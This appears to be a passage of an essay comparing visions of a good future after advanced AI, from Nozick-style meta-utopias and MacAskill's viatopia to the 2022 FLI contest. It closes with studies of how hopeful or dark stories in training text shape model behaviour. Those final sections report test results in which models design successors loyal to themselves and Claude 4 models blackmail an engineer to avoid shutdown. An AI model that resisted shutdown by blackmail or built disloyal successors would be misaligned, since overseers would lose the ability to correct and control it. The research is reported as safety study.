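The lawsuit helps least where the neglect is worst, because a girl who has never heard of courts won't go to one. Damages at twenty also can't give her the education she missed. Trade doesn't solve this either, since a community can sell furniture through two trusted elders while everyone else stays at home.

Alexander deals with almost exactly this case, using the example of an atheist and lesbian daughter in a conservative Christian colony. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free flight to another colony the next day, and UniGov will destroy the city if anybody tries to stop her. Because an abused or frightened child may not know she can leave, every child must also take a class from a UniGov teacher about the other colonies. Alexander admits this isn't a perfect solution.

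UniGov lets each colony decide how much it hears from outside, but the class is an exception. Her parents may believe that a good childhood is one without such alternatives, and UniGov overrules them. A system that didn't would be hard to defend, but this means UniGov has a view about what every child should know and enforces it with an army. The flight also takes her away from everyone she loves, and that kind of loss keeps unhappy people where they are.

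Karnofsky doesn't say what happens in his world to children born behind a door, who never stood in the waiting room. If they all go to the room at eighteen, no community can keep its children from learning about the other worlds. If they inherit their parents' arrangement, a girl whose parents chose to forget the room might never hear of it, and the rule protecting her parents' choice would stop others from telling her.

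Someone must therefore decide what a child is owed before each system can offer her a free choice. That decision is a small part of the destination, and people with different ideas of a good life will disagree about it. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) considers Nozick's system arguably the nearest thing to a consensus about a good world after AGI, and describes the same conflict for whole cultures. Open borders may let one aggressive culture absorb the rest, while closed borders protect a culture by trapping its members.

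Ramsahoye adds a danger that Nozick's thought experiment rules out. A government with advanced AI might design people who never want to leave. The embassy would be open but unvisited, and outsiders couldn't tell from that whether the girl was happy or had been designed to stay.

### Why most pleasant futures might fall far short

Supporters of an open-ended vision can also argue that anyone picking a destination now would probably pick the wrong one. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the longest case for this. It uses a scale on which 0 is the value of extinction and 1 is the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach. A future is "mostly great" above 0.5 and a eutopia above 0.9.

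They test their argument on what they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, nature has recovered and animals barely suffer. Most people would be delighted with this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. Their argument has four steps:

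1. One moral mistake can cost a society much of its potential value, even if few people notice. Slavery and the subjection of women lasted for thousands of years, and many people saw nothing wrong with them.
2. A rich and free society could still make many such mistakes. It might create too few people or too many, mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or divide up space badly.
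3. These issues multiply, so a very low score on one ruins the total, however well society does on the others.
4. So unless people deliberately aim for the best futures, they will probably end up far below them.

The first step has good support from history, and it doesn't depend on one moral outlook. Religious conservatives, environmentalists and socialists all think the present world has gone badly wrong, though for different reasons. The second step is also plausible. If digital minds can suffer, for example, their owners could be rich, happy and well-meaning and still treat them as software.

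The argument depends mostly on the third step. To illustrate it, Forethought scores a future on five issues, with each score drawn at random between 0 and 1, and multiplies the scores. If every issue scores one half, the future is worth about 3% of a perfect one. The table compares this with adding the same five scores and dividing by five. The first three figures for multiplying come from Forethought, and the others follow from the same random scores.

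| | Scores multiply | Scores add up |
|---|---|---|
| Average future | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Future that beats three-quarters of the others | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| Future that beats 999 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Share of futures at least half as good as that one | about 1.5% | about 69% |

The answer depends on which column is closer to the truth. A future that scores 0.9 on four issues and 0.1 on the fifth is worth less than 0.07 if the scores are multiplied and 0.74 if they are averaged. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a person whose life is going well apart from chronic pain or severe depression. Such a life may be much worse than its other details suggest, but few people would say it has lost nine-tenths of its value. The example therefore supports something between multiplying and averaging.

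The model also treats the five scores as unrelated, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might be wise about other things too. In the extreme case, where every issue gets the same score, the average future is worth about 0.17 and about 13% of futures are mostly great, more than eight times as many as before. This suggests a strategy of improving whatever makes a society good at answering all these questions.

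MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that adding up value across space makes the target narrower. Suppose each part of the universe contributes its own value to the total. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. To come close to the maximum, a society would also have to use nearly all the resources in those galaxies for the best purposes, which the two expect to be far better than ordinary good ones. This argument doesn't answer people who add up different kinds of good, such as happiness and freedom, within one society.

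Another way out is to say that value has a ceiling, which a happy solar system already comes close to. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that many views of this kind are demanding in another way. If good and bad things each have their own ceiling, one star system's worth of misery among 10<sup>22</sup> stars could stop a future from being mostly great. If the ceiling instead applies to the good minus the bad, good futures become easy to reach. But then a tiny change in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia, which seems absurd.

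People who disagree about what is best will also disagree about which risks to take. Forethought compares a cautious plan with a bold one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with the remaining 10% split between eutopia and extinction. The bold plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. One method of combining moral views makes the bold plan far worse than extinction, while another makes it much better than the cautious plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to know which method is right, so their argument doesn't settle which plan to choose.

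The low scores can also mislead readers. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one may sound barren, even though it could be a world like ours with all the pain removed. Someone who would be happy living there needn't feel deprived just because a philosopher can describe a greater future.

### Viatopia

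If few possible futures are near-best and nobody knows which ones, it makes sense for a society to improve its ability to choose among them before committing to one. MacAskill calls a society that has done this a viatopia, which Forethought defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what job she wants but knows that a good education will help, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around.

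He and Toby Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates at length what sort of future would be best. That would be one kind of viatopia, and a world that stopped at Tool AI for a while might be another.

To describe what a viatopia needs, MacAskill borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which are useful to people whatever else they want. He suggests that a society's primary goods might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help people choose, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging debates so that better arguments tend to win.

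The list is less neutral than it looks. Someone who thinks wealth corrupts people won't want more of it, and the parents in the closed community may not want their daughter to reflect on her values. Some of the goods also conflict. MacAskill wants to keep many futures possible, but he also wants institutions that are hard to overturn, which would rule some futures out.

MacAskill's list includes both abundance and low risk but doesn't weight them, so it can't settle his own example of whether to speed up AI or slow it down. He calls the list provisional, and he could settle this choice by ranking safety first, on the grounds that extinction is permanent, whereas people can still get rich later. That would be reasonable, but he would have to justify the delay to people who are ill now and might be helped by faster progress.

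Charbel Raphael suggests combining viatopia with local experiments and a budget for solving urgent problems one at a time, and thinks agreeing on shared values will be the hard part. People would have to agree deeply enough to accept the result of a debate they had lost.

### Stratified utopia

Perhaps people don't have to agree, because they want different parts of the universe. Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* divides human hopes into mundane and exotic. Mundane hopes include raising children, going to weekend parties and keeping Jerusalem or Mecca as they are. People can satisfy these on or near Earth. Exotic hopes, such as creating as much well-being as possible, need vast resources, but the resources can be billions of light years away.

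In Nardo's bargaining example, the mundane side mainly wants nearby resources and the exotic side mainly wants distant ones. Each side values the resources it mainly wants a hundred times as much as the others. If they split everything equally, each gets 50.5 points. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything far away, each gets 100, almost twice as much, and neither has to change its mind.

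Nardo imagines a future with ten layers. The innermost is today's Earth without atrocities such as extreme poverty and factory farming. Further out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies or move into virtual worlds. The outermost layers may contain nothing a human would recognise as a mind. This future includes both the cosy utopias that Karnofsky's readers preferred and the strange ones that Yudkowsky expected.

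Nardo puts the chance of such an outcome at about 5%, by multiplying four estimates:

- a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most
- a 50% chance that both kinds of hope have similar influence when people divide the resources
- a 45% chance that they still want different things by then
- a 30% chance that the arrangement lasts

The essay's harshest commenter pointed out that some people's utopias are intolerable to others. For example, someone who sees wild nature as an enormous amount of suffering can't happily share a universe with someone who wants to preserve it. Nardo replies that people who care that much about suffering usually care about the whole universe, so they would mostly want the distant resources. But Nardo concedes that contested holy places are a real problem, because offering distant galaxies doesn't resolve a dispute between two religions that want different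 buildings on the same hill.

The inner layers raise the problem of the closed community again. Nardo wants firewalls to stop people there from learning about the outer layers, because ordinary life might seem pointless by comparison. A girl born on the innermost layer would grow old without knowing that people elsewhere live for centuries. Nardo finds this unjust and suggests moving people to another layer when they die, if they would agree to it on reflection. The girl would still have no choice until her life on the innermost layer was over.

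### Describing ends anyway

Ngo's "Characterising utopia" lists dozens of improvements that a good future might bring to individual lives, relationships and humanity as a whole, but doesn't combine them into a single world. The improvements include an end to ageing, new kinds of happiness, friendships that last for centuries and much less loneliness. A separate list covers changes that could be good or bad, such as giving up privacy, merging minds or redesigning one's own personality. A reader can accept some items and reject others, which is harder with a finished world such as *Walden Two*.

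A list like this gives the open-ended systems detail they lack about what people need. Ngo hopes that children will get to know and learn from many adults outside their families, and thinks communities shouldn't shut them off from the wider society they will join. With that in mind, a designer can see that besides an unlocked gate, the girl needs to have met people who live differently, and perhaps needs someone who will take her in.

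Ngo's list has the opposite weakness. He describes what would be good but not what to do when two good things conflict, and he admits he doesn't know how to solve many of the problems in the way. MacAskill has that difficulty too. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, he thinks the strongest argument against working on better futures is that nobody knows how much difference such work could make. He and Ngo could easily use each other's work, since a society that means to reflect on its values needs some descriptions of good lives to consider.

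### What people can postpone

Viatopia can obviously be criticized for putting off the hard question of where to end up, but postponing it is sometimes sensible. People who haven't yet met a digital mind are poorly placed to decide how many there should be, and later generations may know much more. Waiting helps if the choice is still open to them.

Some choices won't stay open if people delay them. Forethought expects early space settlement to capture nearly all the resources humanity will ever have. If governments put off deciding who may claim them, whoever owns the fastest ships will decide for everyone. Nardo's division of the universe would then depend on whether that owner wanted to trade. If a company creates a billion digital workers before anyone agrees on their rights, it has already chosen how to treat them. Giving them all votes later could hand them control of the government.

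An open-ended vision therefore needs rules about what nobody may do yet, such as a fifty-year ban on claiming other star systems or a limit on creating digital minds. Such rules are not neutral either, since a ban on settlement delays the future that Bostrom's narrator longs for and suits people who want to leave the stars alone. But the best defence of choosing a way station first is that a temporary ban is easier to reverse than ownership of star systems across the galaxy.

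AI is already shaping one of these choices. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people may hand more and more decisions to AI systems as they come to trust them, while a few people at a handful of companies decide how those systems use their discretion. The girl in the closed community might ask such a system whether she should leave. It could encourage her to look around, tell her to listen to her parents, or give her only the address of the embassy. Its makers have to choose how to train it to respond before a long reflection can settle the question.

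## Whether any of these visions has worked as a target

A way station such as viatopia can be a target just as a finished utopia can, provided that people can steer by it. Five questions test whether they can:

- **Could people tell whether they had reached it?** "Humanity flourishes" fails, because almost anybody could claim it at any time. "Inspectors can account for nearly every advanced AI chip" passes.
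- **Does the path depend on choices?** Nobody can decide that alignment will be easy, but a government can decide to pay for inspections.
- **Does it survive less favourable facts?** If AGI arrives ten years early, people should still know what to do next.
- **Would the people who live in it accept it?** They would need to know how it works and be free to refuse, since people can get used to a bad future.
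- **Has anyone acted on it?** Praising a vision or writing another one doesn't count. Somebody must have spent money, changed a rule or built something to bring that world closer.

| Vision | Could people tell? | Choices or luck? | Survives worse facts? | Would people accept it? | Has anyone acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Letter from Utopia" | No, it describes no signs of arrival | Choices, but only ageing research is definite | Yes, because it commits to so few | Only an invented narrator vouches for it | A midwinter speech, but no known project |
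| *Deep Utopia* | Yes, nothing needs human effort | Luck, since everything has already gone well | No, by design | Reviewers disagree | No known case |
| 2022 contest worlds | Yes, each has a dated timeline | Both, and many assume easy alignment | Mostly not, if AGI comes early | Some have refusers, and a public vote is the only check | No known policy |
| *AI Pathways* | Partly, through forecasting questions | Choices, such as stopping short of AGI | Tool AI fails if one developer defects | Untested | Funding for more visions and forecasts |
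| Plan A | Yes, starting with a verified deal | Mostly choices by two governments | Partly, since it can wait once there is a deal | Untested | Recommended grants for monitoring devices |

The visions that are easiest to check are also the easiest to prove wrong. The Letter is hard to check because its advice to a reader in 2050 would be the same in almost any world. A full contest timeline contains at least 46 events, so some were bound to be wrong within a year or two. A writer can reduce this problem by explaining which steps are essential. In Plan A, the two governments can miss the 2040 date and still continue with the plan, but the plan depends on the verified deal.

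Writers have done least to test whether people would accept these visions. The contest's public vote and Karnofsky's survey come closest, but both measured reactions to descriptions. Wealth and cures may not be enough to win people over. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes the future in Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" as one where AI does everything essential and "loving, paternalistic intelligences" replace people in the economy. Zhou mentions it alongside a friend who prompted Claude for a couple of days and set a speedrunning record in a Pokémon game he had never run, without doing what record-holders do. Someone who objects to AI replacing human effort in this way might not be persuaded by Amodei's vision, even if he is right about every disease.

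### What came of the contest

The Future of Life Institute stated its goals for the 2022 contest in advance, so the contest's results are easier to trace than those of a book or a letter.

The Future of Life Institute hoped first of all that its worldbuilding contest would get people thinking more positively about the future. In its announcement, it also considered working with film-makers on fiction based on the winning worlds, or publishing the short stories in major outlets. It later made *Imagine A World*, a podcast about eight winning entries, and asked listeners whether they would want to live in each world and, if not, what they would prefer.

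The Future of Life Institute also helped to run a scriptwriting contest, Blue Sky, with the Writers Guild of America East and Hollywood, Health and Society, an organisation that works with screenwriters. Jones calls this "very much a follow-up initiative". Writers had to submit the pilot episode of a television series set in a future that most people would like and that could be reached from the present. They invented their own futures instead of adapting the winners of the earlier contest. The institute's list of later projects describes the brief but doesn't mention a finished series.

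Entrants in the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest imagined a good 2045, and other people listened to them talk about it. The institute's published results give the number of entrants but don't measure whether anyone's outlook changed. On its project page, the institute still describes positive visions as "in short supply".

The second goal was to find policies to investigate and perhaps campaign for, which the organisers thought the answers about arms races and safety might suggest. The Future of Life Institute says on its competition page that it hopes the worlds will inspire "real-world initiatives", but neither that page nor the list of later projects includes a policy credited to an entry. The institute also warns that the ideas in the podcast are not its own positions, which is sensible because one winner imagines a world with a single AI and another imagines one full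 of independent digital persons. A vision can only work as a target if somebody adopts it, and the institute chose not to adopt these.

The institute's policy work has since supported a quite different future from the one that contest entrants had to imagine. The contest required AGI, whereas the Tool AI scenario in *AI Pathways*, which the institute lists among its projects, doesn't include it. The institute also promotes a public statement against unsafe superintelligence. This doesn't prove that the contest had no influence.

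The organisers had claimed a precedent for turning imagined worlds into policy. The announcement says that "several ongoing FLI policy initiatives" began at the 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit, but doesn't name them. There may have been several, but Aguirre's example, AI assistants with a duty to their users, accounts for only one idea and two papers. Gronlund's *Augmented Intelligence Summit* (2019) gives the programme, but it was published two months before the event, so it can't show what came out of the summit.

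After groups had designed an "Earth 2045", the programme called for red teams to attack it over several rounds while blue teams defended it. This would have been a good test of whether a vision holds up under less favourable conditions. Contest entrants faced judges and public comments, but nobody was assigned to attack their worlds. Wagner suggested a companion contest on how everything could go horribly wrong. The organisers said they planned further exercises with other ground rules, including more radical ones, but the project list contains no second worldbuilding contest.

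The third goal was to meet collaborators from outside the Future of Life Institute's usual circle. The Kenyan team behind "Digital Nations" seems to fit that goal, but other winners were closer to the institute's existing circle. According to the institute's podcast notes, five of the seven people behind "Core Central" were at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Another researcher from that centre, Shahar Avin, was already on the programme of the 2019 summit.

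The institute's most regular partner in later work on positive futures has been the Foresight Institute. The two are linked through the worldbuilding course, *AI Pathways*, the grant for Existential Hope and a February 2024 hackathon on institutions for developing advanced AI safely. Foresight's Allison Duettmann was also on the 2019 programme, so the contest didn't create that partnership. The project list mentions no work with a contestant, but it doesn't name any individual partners.

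The fourth goal was to improve the institute's messages about risk by pairing warnings with something hopeful. *Tomorrow's AI*, a website the institute launched in August 2025, comes close to this. It offers 13 interactive scenarios, some good and some bad, and invites readers to decide which to pursue. But the project page doesn't attribute the site to the contest. The institute's August and September 2026 newsletters were titled "The most urgent warning shot yet" and "Dangerously close". Cheerful titles would have been odd after a summer in which OpenAI had lost control of an AI system, but these don't suggest that hopeful messages have become the institute's usual style.

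### Whether hope makes people work

A vision that nobody adopts as a target might still help by encouraging people to keep working toward a good future. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the contest, Aguirre argues that people increasingly treat capitalism and technology as forces they can only endure. He considers this disempowering, because societies make real choices, just as individuals do. He says a person who wants a good career may not get the one they pictured, but will probably come closer than someone with no goal. He also compares society to a parent, who has to imagine everything that could hurt a child but will miss the child's opportunities by imagining nothing else.

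The opposite worry is that pleasant visions make people complacent. Someone who has read twenty accounts of a peaceful 2045 may conclude that others are dealing with the problem and give their time or money to something else. Kokotajlo feared that the contest would become a tool for "self-deception", since readers might not notice when a writer had assumed an easier version of the problem.

These arguments apply to different readers. A reader in despair may need to see that success is possible, as Alexander did before Plan A, while one who already expects things to go well needs to know what remains to be done. Amodei's essay is less useful to the second reader because it describes many of the benefits as inevitable. Plan A gives both readers something to do, since somebody has to build the monitoring devices before AI takes over AI research.

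Aguirre's analogy and Alexander's experience make the motivating effect plausible, but they can't show how common it is or whether complacency outweighs it. To investigate this, researchers could randomly assign people to read a hopeful scenario, a grim one or an unrelated text. A month later, they could count how many in each group had donated, applied for a course or written to a politician, since asking how inspired people felt would measure only their mood.

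### Hopeful stories as training text

People have also found a use for hopeful writing about AI that Bostrom and the contestants didn't plan. Laine and Hinder suspected that AI systems could pick up bad behaviour from gloomy writing about AI. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) calls the many frightening stories in AI training text scary bedtime stories. Stories about well-behaved AI might have the opposite effect. People call this "hyperstition", the idea that a story can help make itself true.

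In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook guessed that training collections contain about a billion words of fiction about AI and that the AI misbehaves in 70% of it, which leaves 300 million words about good AI. A model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so 3,000 books would double that amount for about $7,000.

Silverbook received $5,000 from Alexander's grants programme. Alexander had earlier helped write a sceptical post about hyperstition. It ended with the remark that if the idea were true, a few thousand books about good AI would solve alignment. "At the time, I thought I was joking", he wrote in the grant announcement, which *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) reprints.

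The project produced 5,000 AI-generated novels. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook, writing as Aaron, explains that he gave the models existing plots because they are bad at knowing when to end a story. About 2,000 of the plots came from summaries of popular fiction out of copyright, and the rest came from an online collection. In one novel, Huckleberry Finn travels with a helpful AI companion that doesn't turn evil. Silverbook thought the best models could produce text that was "nearly enjoyable to read". *Machining Friction*, an essay about the project, says the books are probably mind-numbingly dull, but that literary quality isn't the aim. Orwell considered dullness the great fault of utopias, but it may not matter if the reader is a machine.

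#### What the 2026 experiment found

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the broader idea that writing about AI affects how AI behaves. It compared four small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and trained on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). The models differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI behaving badly in one model's training text and well in the other's.

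The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Training text about AI | Scenarios the documents covered | New scenarios |
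|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

Much of the benefit remained after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on additional good examples. The extra documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

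Writing about dangerous AI was sometimes useful. The extra documents about bad AI made no difference on new scenarios, and after assistant training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, which required describing the danger. Researchers also tested models with a scenario about a successor that came from *AI 2027*'s story of Agent-4, which is about failure.

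The fall from 45% to 9% came from documents that mostly resembled short articles about what an AI did in a particular crisis, though some took the form of science fiction. It doesn't show that hopeful novels work. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues used Silverbook's novels and a second set of stories, and both did much worse than the crisis documents. Novels spend many words on scenery and other characters, and most of these stories didn't show AI in high-stakes situations. The crisis documents also resembled the test, which probably helped. In the test, models chose between two written options, which is easier than behaving well during a long task, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

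The second set of stories was meant to avoid AI's bad reputation altogether. *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook's progress report, describes 40,000 short stories about angelic beings, named with an unfamiliar symbol, who help people in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. Researchers trained a model on the stories, then told it that it was one of these beings. The results were mildly positive, but plain, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better. Silverbook suspects that the stories, though too repetitive for people to enjoy, were not repetitive enough for training.

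#### Stories that explain the reasons

Anthropic had more success with fiction. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

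Researchers trained models on stories about AI acting in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Many showed ordinary difficult conversations and described the AI's reasons, such as why it set a boundary or stayed calm. The stories were not about blackmail, but adding about 12,000 of them to other training documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

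Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features of the stories mattered, and say that any stories about kind, ethical AI might work. Their results don't contradict the novels' failure, because Anthropic used larger models and wrote its stories to explain good decisions. Fiction was less efficient than conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. Those conversations reduced misconduct from 22% to around 1%, using only three million tokens.

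*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a LessWrong post, objects to the company's public statement that text about evil AI was the original source of the blackmail. The model could also have learned from stories about human blackmailers, or simply noticed that the test had given it an engineer's affair to use. A defender replied that the success of good stories shows that early training matters. Both points seem right. Good stories can correct a fault that bad stories didn't cause, so the experiment is better evidence that good stories help than that text about evil AI caused the blackmail.

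The post's author also doubts that a superhuman AI would stay in a friendly character forever, and expects many of the added stories to be naive because a realistic good future is hard to imagine. The naivety may matter less than it seems, because a training story needs an AI that makes good decisions but doesn't need a good society. A kind AI added to Huckleberry Finn, for example, could make good decisions in a society that still has slavery. These stories give developers a target for an AI's character but don't show what the AI should help people build.

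A story's human characters may also influence a model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were trained on 6,000 stories about humans, their AI assistant took on the traits of the characters it resembled. The helpful assistant could pick up a habit from helpful people in the stories, even though no AI appeared in them. A hopeful novel with an honest AI and a charming, manipulative human hero might therefore teach a model to manipulate.

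Anyone can now try to influence models in this way. CaML and Sentient Futures' *Make the future non-human beings deserve* offers $5,000 in prizes and asks people to generate stories that encourage concern for animals and other non-human minds. Other groups could just as easily generate stories in which a good AI obeys one government or religion, and developers would then have to decide which stories to train on.
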